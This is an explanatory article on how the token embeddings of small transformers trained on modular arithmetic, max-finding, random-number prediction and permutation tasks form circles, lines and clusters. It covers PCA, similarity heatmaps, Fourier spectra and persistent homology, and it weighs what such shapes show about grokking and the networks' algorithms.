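# Reading geometric structure in the token embeddings of transformers trained on algorithmic tasks

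## Token embeddings and the tools for seeing their shape

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of discrete symbols, called tokens, and predicts another token. Large language models are transformers, but researchers also train very small ones on tasks with known answers, such as arithmetic, to work out what a trained network computes. A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its token embedding. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network. In networks that have learned arithmetic, the embeddings, plotted as points, often form a recognisable shape: a circle, a line, a set of clusters or a helix. Researchers have used such shapes to guess what procedure the network runs, but only some of those guesses held up when tested.

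Most of this work uses modular addition. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. A 12-hour clock works this way with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Researchers usually pick a prime p, such as 59, 97 or 113. With p = 113 there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs (a, b), so an experimenter can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others.

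### A small transformer, part by part

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a typical network of this kind. Its input is three tokens: the numbers a and b, and an equals sign. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in the number's place and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix has one row of 128 numbers for each token, and multiplying it by a one-hot vector selects that token's row, which is called the token embedding. The network then adds a second learned vector that marks the token's position in the sequence.

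Attention then moves information between positions. The network has four attention heads. Each computes weights over the tokens and adds a weighted mix of their transformed vectors to the vector at the equals sign. That vector now depends on both a and b. A feedforward layer multiplies it by a matrix to get 512 numbers, replaces the negative ones with zero (ReLU), and multiplies by another matrix to return to 128. The output layer turns the result into 113 logits, one score for each candidate answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

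Many experiments strip this design down. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) holds attention constant, which amounts to adding the two embeddings, and the whole network then fits in three lines:

x = E_a + E_b

h = ReLU(W_h x + b_h)

logits = W_o h + b_o

Here E_a is the embedding of a, and the W's and b's are learned matrices and vectors. The embeddings in that study have only two dimensions, so one can plot them directly. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, dropped attention and fed the two concatenated embeddings to a feedforward network with two hidden layers of 100 units. All these designs keep an embedding matrix with one row per number, which makes the shapes easy to compare across studies. Findings about how the later layers use a shape are harder to carry over from one design to another.

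### Why any order must have been learned

Any two different one-hot vectors are the same distance apart and have a dot product of zero, so in the input, 7 is no closer to 8 than to 50. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) emphasized this when they introduced these experiments in *Grokking*. Their network never receives numbers in decimal notation, and it can learn about a token only from the equations that contain it. The embeddings start out random.

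Renaming all the tokens according to a fixed code would therefore leave the training problem unchanged. Power and colleagues gave an example: for a prime p, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1, with the tokens renamed. When p = 5, the successive powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4, 3 modulo 5, so each non-zero number is 2 raised to an exponent from 0 to 3. To multiply 4 by 3, we add their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, which is 1 modulo 4, so the product is 2 to the power 1, or 2. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 is 2 modulo 5. If a network trained on this multiplication table arranged its embeddings in a circle by exponent, the order around the circle would be 1, 2, 4, 3, which would look scrambled to a viewer who expected 1, 2, 3, 4.

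So when trained embeddings respect the structure of arithmetic, that structure came from the training equations, though it may emerge late in training. In one run on division modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw near-perfect accuracy on the training half of the table in under a thousand steps, while accuracy on the unseen half took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. They called this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues, training on 30 percent of the pairs modulo 113, saw the jump after about 10,000 passes through the data. It did not happen without regularisation, such as a steady pull of the weights towards zero.

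Grokking is a large part of why researchers study these embeddings. A network can memorise its training pairs without any order among the tokens, but to answer unseen pairs it must have learned something about how the entries in the operation table are related. Power and colleagues had already reported circular patterns in plots of their networks' output layers. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, then plotted a transformer's input embeddings at several stages of training and found that structure emerged at the same time as accuracy on unseen pairs. The timing suggests a link, but the plots alone cannot show that the later layers use the structure.

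### PCA, similarity matrices and the Fourier transform

Nobody can look at 113 points in 128 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to flatten them. Subtract the average embedding from every embedding, write x_a for what remains of token a, and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix X with p rows and d columns. PCA looks for the direction, a vector v of length 1, along which the projections x_a · v vary most. It then looks for the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to that one, and so on. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, explain, the solutions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning:

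S v = μ v, with S = XᵀX / (p − 1)

The eigenvalue μ is the variance along v. Dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of the total variance that v explains. A plot of the first two components shows the points projected onto the plane closest to them, as measured by the sum of squared distances.

The sign of each principal component is arbitrary, so the same circle may run clockwise in one PCA plot and anticlockwise in another. If two eigenvalues are equal, PCA determines only the plane that the two directions span, so the plot may be rotated by any angle. Jolliffe and Cadima describe the main uses of PCA as descriptive rather than inferential. This is a fair caution, since a flat picture can hide structure or make it appear where there is none.

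A similarity matrix avoids flattening. It is a table with one entry for each pair of tokens, holding either the dot product of their embeddings or the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = E_a · E_b / (|E_a| |E_b|)

Researchers usually draw the table of similarities between embeddings as a heatmap. *Learning the Simplicity of Scattering Amplitudes* (2024) gives an example from a transformer that works on particle physics formulas and has 512-dimensional embeddings. Each integer's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its two neighbours' embeddings, and 4 and 8 are also unusually similar, perhaps because of their common divisors. The table uses every dimension, so no information is lost through projection. But the visible pattern depends on the order of the rows, and a regular table can look like noise if the rows are in the wrong order.

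The Fourier transform, for its part, puts a direct question to the embeddings: how much do they rise and fall periodically as the token's number increases? For each frequency k, Ding and colleagues compute

F_k = Σ_a e^(−2πika/p) E_a

where the sum runs over all p tokens. This is less forbidding than it looks. The real part of F_k adds up all the embeddings, each weighted by cos(2πka/p), and the imaginary part does the same with sines (and a minus sign). The result is a pair of vectors in the embedding space. If the embeddings contain a circle on which token a sits at angle 2πka/p, the pair spans the plane of that circle, and the squared length |F_k|² measures the circle's size. Frequencies k and p − k describe the same circle run in opposite directions, so for an odd p only (p − 1)/2 frequencies need checking.

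In a random embedding matrix, all frequencies have roughly similar strength. Training leaves only a few of them strong. Ding and colleagues typically found three to five, with the rest close to zero. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size.

PCA computes its directions from the embeddings alone, while the Fourier transform uses waves fixed in advance as functions of the tokens' numeric labels. Shuffling the labels leaves the points in a PCA plot where they were, but it spreads out a spectrum that had a few sharp peaks. A sharp spectrum therefore provides evidence about arithmetic that an unlabelled ring of points does not.

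### How the tools are connected

PCA starts from XᵀX, which compares dimensions. The similarity matrix, computed with dot products after subtracting the average embedding, is G = XXᵀ, which compares tokens. Both have the same non-zero eigenvalues, which the covariance matrix divides by p − 1. If u is a unit eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the tokens' coordinates on the matching principal component are the entries of √λ · u. G is therefore enough to draw the PCA plot.

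Now suppose that the similarity of two tokens depends only on their difference modulo p, so that G_ab = g(a − b) for some function g. Then 3 is as similar to 5 as 4 is to 6, and as p − 1 is to 1. Each row of G is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Gray (2006), in *Toeplitz and Circulant Matrices*, gives this as the definition of a circulant matrix. Its eigenvectors are easy to find by trying a wave whose entry at token b is e^(2πikb/p). Multiply row a of the matrix by this wave, and put m for a − b:

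Σ_b g(a − b) e^(2πikb/p) = e^(2πika/p) · Σ_m g(m) e^(−2πikm/p)

The first factor on the right is the wave again. The second does not depend on a, so it is the eigenvalue, λ_k. Bamieh (2018) stresses in *Discovering Transforms* that the waves are the same for every circulant matrix of a given size. Only the eigenvalues vary, and they are the Fourier transform of the matrix's defining row or column.

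Similarity is symmetric, so g(m) = g(−m), which makes the eigenvalues real and forces λ_k to equal λ_(p−k). The cosine wave and the sine wave of frequency k therefore share one eigenvalue. With the scaling from above, the coordinates of token a on that pair of components are

√(2λ_k / p) · (cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

and this is a circle. The Fourier transform of the embeddings gives the same numbers once more, since |F_k|² / p = λ_k. When similarity depends only on the difference, then, the variances from PCA, the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix and the Fourier spectrum are one list in three notations.

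The argument requires only that similarity depend on differences alone, whatever the cause. It doesn't assume that the network performs addition or uses the embeddings in any particular way. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove a version of it for words in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the interval between them, and embeddings that reflect this statistic place the months on a circle, even if the model never calculates with dates.

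In trained networks the condition holds only roughly. An ordinary number line has ends, so the similarity between numbers may depend on their distance without wrapping round. The eigenvectors are then close to waves except near the ends. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, found this case in a network trained to report the largest number seen so far, where each number was one of 1,000 possible values. After they set aside the one direction that tracks size, distance alone accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in similarity among numbers below 800.

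Keeping only a few frequencies also adds ripples to a similarity heatmap. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) starts from an ideal circulant table in which each item resembles only its near neighbours, then discards all but the largest eigenvalues. The resulting similarities ripple, with faint bumps far from the diagonal. These bumps can come from fitting many dimensions into few, so a bump doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned a relationship between two distant numbers. When several circles are present, PCA may not separate them cleanly, because principal components can mix frequencies with nearly equal eigenvalues. Ding and colleagues found that pairs of principal components matched the Fourier circles only loosely.

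### A worked example with five tokens

With p = 5 and frequency 2, token a sits on a circle of radius 1 at an angle of 2 × 360° × a / 5, or 144° × a. Subtracting full turns puts tokens 0 to 4 at 0°, 144°, 288°, 72° and 216°. Their order around the circle, starting from 0°, is therefore 0, 3, 1, 4, 2.

The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between them. It is cos 144° = −0.81 for a difference of 1 and cos 288° = 0.31 for a difference of 2. Differences of 4 and 3 give the same values, since they are differences of 1 and 2 in the opposite direction.

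| Token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| 1 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 |

Every row is the previous one moved a place to the right. The eigenvalues follow from the first row:

λ_k = 1 + 2(−0.81) cos(72° × k) + 2(0.31) cos(144° × k)

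For k = 0 and k = 1 the terms cancel and the result is 0. For k = 2 it is 1 + 1.31 + 0.19 = 2.5. Frequencies 3 and 4 repeat the values for 2 and 1, so the table has two non-zero eigenvalues, both equal to 2.5. PCA returns two components, each with half the variance, and the radius formula gives √(2 × 2.5 / 5) = 1, which is the radius of the original circle.

In this arrangement, consecutive numbers are the least similar pairs. Neighbours on the circle differ by 3, because 2 × 3 = 6 leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. Ding and colleagues state the general rule that neighbours on a circle of frequency k differ by the number Δ for which kΔ leaves remainder 1 on division by p. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, frequency 14 puts numbers that differ by 8 side by side, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one less than 113. In *Context Staircase* (2026), where the network adds modulo 40, the embeddings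 best matched frequency 19 late in training, and neighbours at that frequency differ by 19.

The arithmetic still works. With five tokens, 3 + 4 is 2 modulo 5, and the angles of tokens 3 and 4 add to 72° + 216° = 288°, which is the angle of token 2. Angles add correctly at every frequency. For a prime p, each frequency also puts every token at a different angle, so nothing in the task favors the familiar order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

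### From shape to encoding to algorithm

Someone who sees such a circle will want to conclude that the network encodes each number as an angle, and then that its algorithm computes the answer from those angles in the later layers. Both claims go beyond the observation that the points lie on a circle.

Inferring an encoding from a plot and inferring an algorithm from that encoding each require separate evidence. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) uses its PCA plots of token embeddings only as qualitative illustration and bases its quantitative claims on Fourier measurements and comparisons with random subsets of tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that two different algorithms can use the same circle. One adds the two angles, and the other averages the two vectors and reads the answer from the slice of the disc where the midpoint falls. Even an encoding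 that can be read out with high accuracy may not be the one the network uses. Hindupur and colleagues could recover a number's value almost perfectly from its embedding with a linear probe, a linear model fitted to the embeddings (R² of 0.98), but the probe's direction had a cosine of only 0.22 with the direction whose manipulation changed how the network compared numbers.

A visible shape can also be incidental, meaning that the network's computation does not use it or that the data or the projection would produce it anyway. Of the six frequencies in the embeddings of Nanda and colleagues' network, only five seem to matter in its later layers. Zhong and colleagues describe a network for addition modulo 59 whose embeddings contain six clear circles. The network could still answer 99.7 percent of questions correctly with only three of them, but 16.7 percent with only the other three. That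 is about ten times the rate of random guessing, so the second set carries some information, but the network hardly relies on it. A viewer could not tell from a plot of the embeddings which circles belong to which set.

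## Circles in plots of modular arithmetic models

### A ring in the output layer

Power and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and a width of 128 to add modulo 97, then plotted the rows of its output matrix, one for each candidate answer. They arranged the rows on a plane using t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but distorts longer distances. When they drew a line from each number to the number 8 places further on, modulo 97, the lines traced a circle.

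The step of 8 comes from the circle's frequency. At frequency 12, numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other on the circle, because 12 × 8 = 96 is one less than 97. The step would be different in a network with another frequency.

Power and colleagues also coloured each point by its remainder when divided by 8, and remarked that networks tend to organise numbers by various residues. In this plot, the colours add no evidence beyond the order of the points around the ring. Steps of 8 from 0 pass through the multiples of 8 up to 96. The next step gives 104 − 97 = 7, and both 7 and the eleven numbers after it leave remainder 7. The ring therefore splits into eight arcs, one for each remainder.

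This result was qualitative. Only some of the networks showed the structure clearly, and it was clearer in those trained with weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. The same was true of a companion plot for permutations, which showed clusters.

A circle in the output matrix doesn't guarantee one in the token embeddings. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, used PCA to plot both for a feedforward network that adds modulo 97, and found a circle in each. They relabelled the tokens so that consecutive labels were adjacent on the embedding circle. Their network put almost everything into a single circle, whereas Ding and colleagues typically found three to five frequencies.

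### Token embeddings before and after generalisation

Liu and colleagues tracked the input embeddings of a transformer as it learned addition modulo 53. Each number had a 256-dimensional embedding. Early on, the model answered all the training pairs correctly but failed to generalise to unseen pairs, and neither PCA nor t-SNE plots of the embeddings showed any structure. Accuracy on the unseen pairs later rose, and when it became perfect, the first two principal components showed a circle.

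A few plots could be lucky picks, so Liu and colleagues also tracked a number over 100 training runs. If s_i is the share of the embeddings' variance along principal component i, the effective dimension is

D = exp(−Σ_i s_i log s_i)

When n components have equal shares, the effective dimension D equals n, so a single perfect circle has D = 2. In the experiments, D rose until the network generalised and then fell steeply. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) describes a similar collapse in the hidden layers of networks trained on modular addition. The effective dimension of those layers stayed high for most of training, then dropped sharply near the jump in accuracy on unseen pairs. The drop was strongest in the deepest layer.

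Liu and colleagues cautioned that a plot without visible structure does not prove that the embeddings have none, because no dimensionality reduction method is guaranteed to find it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that even a plot from late in training can fail to show a circle if its two axes correspond to different frequencies.

One of their checks shows that PCA can miss important directions during training. They projected the embeddings onto a few principal components, discarded everything else, and measured the network's accuracy again. The first few components from the end of training were enough for 99 percent accuracy. At earlier stages, these final components also preserved accuracy better than the components with the most variance at the time. A PCA plot shows the directions with the most variance, which at those stages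 were not yet the ones that mattered most for the answers. Unlike a plot, this check shows that the network can do without the discarded dimensions, but it doesn't show how the network uses the ones that remain.

They also projected the random starting embeddings onto the final axes and saw much of the eventual structure already there. They suggest that training prunes away the other dimensions and completes an arrangement that was partly present by chance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since fifty-three random vectors in 256 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, and some linear map to the plane will then put them on a circle. The axes also came from embeddings trained from those same starting values, without weight decay to erase them.

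### Bands in the similarity matrix

Heatmaps of the similarity between embeddings do not require choosing a plane. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (Salah and Yevick, 2025) uses them to study a feedforward network that adds modulo 53. The network concatenates the two token embeddings and passes them through a hidden layer of 256 units. Salah and Yevick trained it on half of the input pairs and plotted the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings at four points in training.

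At the start of training, the heatmap was noise. After 300 epochs (passes through the training data), when training accuracy had reached its maximum, faint lines appeared parallel to the diagonal. By epoch 450 the lines had become clearer bands, and test accuracy was beginning to rise. By epoch 1,200 the whole table had a regular pattern. Bands parallel to the diagonal mean that similarity depends on the difference between two numbers, the condition that puts embeddings on circles. Salah and Yevick propose using the bands to predict grokking, but the evidence that the bands appear before test accuracy rises comes from inspecting a few heatmaps by eye.

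They found a second sign in the individual entries of the embedding matrix. The entries start with a bell-shaped distribution and end up in two groups, around +0.4 and −0.4, whatever the initialisation. Salah and Yevick attribute the two peaks to symmetries in the data. Waves could explain how the peaks form. A cosine wave changes slowly near its top and bottom, so if each column mostly follows one wave, and the waves have similar heights, a histogram of the entries will have two peaks.

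Salah and Yevick then froze the embeddings at their random starting values and trained only the later layers. The heatmap therefore stayed unstructured, and the network did not grok. This result does not by itself show that the network needs a circle in its embeddings to generalise.

Other experiments are evidence against that conclusion. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues froze random embeddings in a one-layer transformer working modulo 97. The model still grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication, and periodic structure appeared in its output matrix instead. It could probably still learn these tasks because 97 random vectors in 128 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so the next weight matrix can move them into any arrangement, including a circle. In *Let Me Grok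 for You* (2025), Xu, Ni and colleagues fed one-hot vectors directly to a feedforward network for addition modulo 113, and it also generalised after a delay. AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) that with one-hot inputs the first weight matrix acts as a learned embedding.

When Xu and colleagues supplied each number as a list of cosines and sines at preset frequencies, the delay disappeared. A circular input therefore helps, but a network that starts without one can still learn the task. Salah and Yevick's freezing result holds for their network and training settings, and does not establish that networks in general need ordered token embeddings.

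### Counting loops across distance scales

*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo et al., 2026) replaces visual inspection with persistent homology, a method that detects loops in a set of points without projecting them onto a plane. The method connects every two points that lie within a distance ε of each other and fills in the triangle between any three points that are all connected. As ε increases from zero, it records the value at which each loop appears and the value at which triangles fill it in. The difference between these values is the loop's persistence.

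The twelve hour marks on a clock of radius 1 are a simple example. Neighbouring marks are 0.52 apart, so at ε = 0.52 the connections form a loop. The loop lasts until ε = 1.73, when marks four hours apart connect and triangles such as 12–4–8 cover the middle, so its persistence is 1.21. A random cloud of points also contains loops, but most vanish soon after they appear. Researchers therefore treat long-lived loops as features of the shape and short-lived ones as noise.

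Tang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers and feedforward networks with three hidden layers on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197. Both kinds of network had 128-dimensional token embeddings. They trained each network for 60,000 steps on 20, 25 or 30 percent of the pairs, with five random seeds for each combination of modulus and training share. At selected checkpoints they centred and normalised the embeddings and computed the loops.

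In the transformer with p = 197, the largest persistence of any loop stayed at about 0.08 while the network memorised, then rose sharply as it generalised and settled between 0.20 and 0.25. The timing of this rise shifted with the jump in accuracy. Networks trained on 30 percent of the pairs generalised after about 15,000 to 20,000 steps and those trained on 20 percent after 35,000 to 45,000, and persistence also rose earlier in the first group. The total persistence of all loops grew from about 20 to between 30 and 50. In the feedforward network, the largest persistence rose from about 0.08 to between 0.29 and 0.35. The smaller moduli gave similar results.

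The method uses every dimension, which addresses the concern that a ring might exist only in one flat projection. But it uses only the distances between points and, like PCA, ignores the tokens' labels, so a long-lived loop is no evidence that the tokens' order around it respects addition. Tang and colleagues relied on the Fourier spectrum for that evidence. In a representative run, the spectrum was diffuse at first and concentrated on a few frequencies during training.

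### Shuffled labels as a control

Networks change in many ways over 60,000 steps, and loops might form in any network that trains for long enough. To test this, Tang and colleagues shuffled the answers among a share of the training examples and left the test answers correct. A network can still memorise the shuffled examples, but they no longer follow the rule of addition.

With up to 10 percent of the labels shuffled, the transformer still grokked, and the rank correlation between test accuracy and the largest persistence in the embeddings was between 0.69 and 0.80. With 20 percent or more shuffled, the transformer memorised its training data but did not generalise within the 60,000 steps. The correlation at 20 percent was only 0.08, but this is weak evidence because test accuracy that hardly moves cannot correlate strongly with anything. The change in persistence is more informative. Persistence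 rose less as the share of shuffled labels grew, so long training and successful memorisation were not enough to produce the loop.

The results were less consistent for the feedforward network. Even with correct labels, the correlation between loops and accuracy averaged 0.49 in its token embeddings and varied widely between runs, while in its second and third hidden layers it was close to 0.8. Examining only this network's token embeddings would therefore miss the layers where loops tracked accuracy best.

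Tang and colleagues also tested networks that classify images of handwritten digits, a task with no obvious cycle. The largest persistence rose gradually, and no single loop became dominant.

### Whether the structure comes first

If a network needs ordered embeddings to generalise, its embeddings should be ordered by the time test accuracy rises. The studies differ on whether they are.

*ILDR* (2026) describes a geometric score that signals grokking about 400 steps before it happens in modular addition and multiplication, and 2,900 steps before in division. It attributes the longer lead to the difficulty of learning modular inverses. That explanation is doubtful, because for a network that receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, division by non-zero numbers is equivalent to subtraction with the tokens renamed. A more relevant difference may be that the order of the operands matters in division.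 Power and colleagues found that such operations tend to need more training data than closely related symmetric ones.

*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) describes training in three stages. The network first memorises the training data. Its predictions then begin to respect the symmetries of the task, such as giving a + b and b + a the same answer, and test accuracy rises. Only afterwards do the embeddings form a visible circle. Tang and colleagues found a similar delay in their transformer, where test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the topology did. In their feedforward network, the two changed at about the same time.

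| Study | Sign of structure | Timing relative to the rise in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Salah and Yevick | Bands in the similarity heatmap | Before |
| *ILDR* | Geometric score, modular addition | About 400 steps before |
| Liu and colleagues | Circle in the PCA plot | Together with perfect accuracy |
| Tang and colleagues, feedforward network | Persistent homology | At about the same time |
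| Tang and colleagues, transformer | Persistent homology | About 1,000 steps after |
| Hwang and Park | Circle in the PCA plot | After |

The studies use different networks and look for different signs of structure. Faint bands can appear in a heatmap while most of the variance is still noise, but a circle dominates a PCA plot only once the noise has shrunk. Hwang and Park note that the organisation can begin earlier but usually becomes visible only after the effective dimension has fallen. A weak periodic pattern that forms early and becomes prominent later would fit most of the results in the table. The output layer may also develop this structure before the embeddings do, as Tan and colleagues argue, in which case the date at which the structure appears depends on which matrix one plots.

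The studies establish that, in modular addition, ordered embeddings and generalisation usually appear close together, and that the loops do not form when shuffled labels prevent generalisation. Neither finding shows whether the network uses the order. The same training equations shape the embeddings and the later layers, so both could change together even if the later layers used only part of the visible structure. A plot or a loop count also cannot identify the algorithm, because different algorithms can use embeddings arranged in the same circle.

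## Lines and clusters in other algorithmic tasks

Addition modulo p wraps round, so a circle suits it. In other tasks, the tokens have an order with two ends or belong to unordered categories. The token embeddings of networks trained on such tasks often form lines or clusters, and in a few cases researchers have worked out how the later layers use these structures.

### A line for finding the largest number

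To pick the largest of several numbers, a network needs their order but no arithmetic. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has 32-dimensional embeddings, a single attention head and no feedforward layer. On average, they answer 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible inputs correctly.

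The answer comes from the last position in the sequence. From there, the attention head scores all four tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Apart from small terms for position, the score of token k when the last token is q is

s(q, k) = (E_q Q) · (E_k K) / √32

where Q and K are learned matrices. The products (E_q Q) · (E_k K) for all pairs of tokens form a 64 × 64 matrix M. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

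M = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each u has one entry for every possible last token q, and each v has one for every token k that the head may attend to. All these vectors have length 1, so the singular values σ, listed from largest to smallest, measure how much each piece contributes.

In these networks σ₁ is about 7,800 and σ₂ about 13, so the first piece is nearly the whole matrix. The entries of u₁ are all close to 1/8, so the score hardly depends on the last token. The entries of v₁ rise steadily with k, and the score increases by an average of 1.236 each time k increases by 1. Because softmax exponentiates scores, each step multiplies the attention weight by e^1.236, or about 3.4.

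The head then copies what it attends to. Full attention to a token raises that token's logit about 22 points above the others. On the input 7, 41, 12, 40, token 41 gets about 77 percent of the attention and token 40 about 23 percent, so the logit for 41 leads by roughly (0.77 − 0.23) × 22, or 12. The hardest inputs contain three copies of the runner-up. With one 41 and three 40s, token 41 gets only 53 percent of the attention and its lead shrinks to about 1.5. If each step multiplied attention by less than 3, the three 40s would together get more attention than the 41, and the logit for 40 would be higher.

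The order in v₁ is also present in the embeddings. Up to a constant, the entry of v₁ for token k equals E_k · w, where w is a fixed vector that depends on Q, K and u₁, so the embeddings are ordered by size along w. PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, which need not be w. SVD finds w through the weights that use it. This avoids a problem that Hindupur and colleagues met in their running-maximum network, where a probe recovered the numbers almost perfectly along a direction far from the one that affected comparisons.

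Gross and colleagues tested this reading by deleting the part of the attention scores that depends on position, and accuracy did not fall. They also tested it by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy without running every input. One proof, which treats the attention scores, the copying and the direct path from input to output separately, guarantees 95 percent accuracy with about four million times less computation than a full check. Another replaces M with a low-rank approximation and guarantees 67.5 percent. Much of the shortfall arises because a proof must assume that the unexplained remainders combine in the worst possible way. The bounds were tighter in networks where σ₁ dominated σ₂ more strongly, as one would expect if the networks rely mainly on the size direction.

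Theory predicts a line for ordinary addition too, and the number tokens of pretrained language models combine a line with circles.

### Clusters of bit patterns

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers to predict permuted congruential generators, a family of random-number generators that includes the default in the Python library NumPy. Such a generator keeps a hidden number s, called the state, and updates it by the rule

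s → (a·s + c) mod m

The generator then outputs a scrambled version of the state. In the variant whose embeddings Tao and Barkeshli studied most closely, the state has 16 bits. The generator combines the upper and lower halves of the state, keeps eight bits of the result, and rotates them to the right, so that bits that drop off the right-hand end come back on the left. The top three bits of the state determine how far they rotate. Each output is a number from 0 to 255, and each number is one token with a 1,024-dimensional embedding. After training on about a million combinations of a and c, the network predicted sequences from new combinations almost perfectly once it had seen 128 outputs.

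The 256 tokens form 18 clusters on the first two principal components. The first component tracks the number of zero bits in the token. The second tracks the number of unbroken runs of zeros, where the last bit is treated as adjacent to the first.

Token 1 is 00000001 in binary. Rotating its bits gives 00000010, 00000100 and so on, which are the tokens 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. All eight have seven zeros in a single cyclic run, so the powers of two share a cluster although they are far apart as numbers.

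| Token | Binary | Zero bits | Runs of zeros | Even-position ones minus odd-position ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00000001 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 00000010 | 7 | 1 | −1 |
| 128 | 10000000 | 7 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 00000011 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 00000101 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 00001001 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 17 | 00010001 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Rotation changes neither count, so a token always lands in the same cluster as its rotations. But a cluster can also contain tokens that are not rotations of each other, such as 5, 9 and 17, which each have six zeros in two runs. The 256 tokens form 36 classes under rotation, and the plot merges these into 18 clusters, one for each possible combination of the two counts. The clusters therefore add no finding beyond the axes themselves, because if one axis is the number of zeros and the other is the number of runs, the points can only sit at whole-number positions.

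The third component contrasts the bits at even positions with those at odd positions, counting from 0 on the right (last column of the table), so it separates 1, 4, 16 and 64 from 2, 8, 32 and 128. The fourth is roughly a weighted sum of the bits, with weights −1, 2, 1, −2 repeating every four positions. Both patterns are waves along the eight bits, as we would expect from the circulant argument if rotating both tokens together left their similarity unchanged. An exact symmetry would also give the fourth component a partner of equal variance, with the same weights shifted by one bit. Tao and Barkeshli found no such pattern, and they did not interpret components 5 and 6, which showed only weak, mixed dependence on the bits.

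The first four components explain 5.1, 4.0, 3.2 and 2.4 percent of the variance. If the variance were spread evenly over 255 directions, each would explain about 0.4 percent, so these components stand out, but about 85 percent of the variance lies outside them.

The clusters probably come from the generator's rotation step. They also appeared in networks trained on larger states. When Tao and Barkeshli trained one network on several generators together, including some that do not rotate their output, the plot instead showed two broad bands, one of even tokens and one of odd.

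It is less clear how the later layers use the clusters. A network that started from weights trained on an 18-bit state, with a little 18-bit data mixed into its training, reached 97 percent accuracy on a 20-bit state, while a network trained from scratch was still at 4 percent after the same number of steps. Tao and Barkeshli attribute much of this advantage to the embeddings, but the other layers also started from trained weights. They switched off individual attention heads, not directions in the embeddings, and they leave the full mechanism as an open question.

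### Permutations and their cosets

The 120 ways of rearranging five objects, called permutations, form the group S5. In the task of Power and colleagues, each permutation is an abstract token, and the network must predict the permutation that results from applying two of them in sequence. Their t-SNE plot of the output matrix showed clusters, each of which was a coset.

Cosets can be pictured with five people in five chairs, where each permutation is a rule for who moves to which chair. Twenty-four permutations leave the person in chair 5 in place. They form a subgroup, because doing one after another still leaves that person in place. Following each of these 24 with the same permutation, one that moves the person in chair 5 to chair 2, gives 24 results that also move that person to chair 2. These results form a left coset of the subgroup. If that permutation comes first instead, the 24 results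 all bring the same person to chair 5, and they form a right coset. There are five left cosets and five right cosets, and each set of five divides up all 120 permutations.

The permutations that leave chair 1 fixed form a subgroup of the same kind. Two such subgroups are conjugate, meaning that relabelling the chairs turns one into the other.

The subgroup in the plot of Power and colleagues consists of the ten symmetries of a pentagon whose corners are labelled 0, 3, 1, 2, 4 in order. Each cluster in the plot was a coset of this subgroup or of one of its conjugates. The plot did not show what the network does with the clusters, and two research groups later gave different explanations for a simpler network.

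### Matrices or cosets

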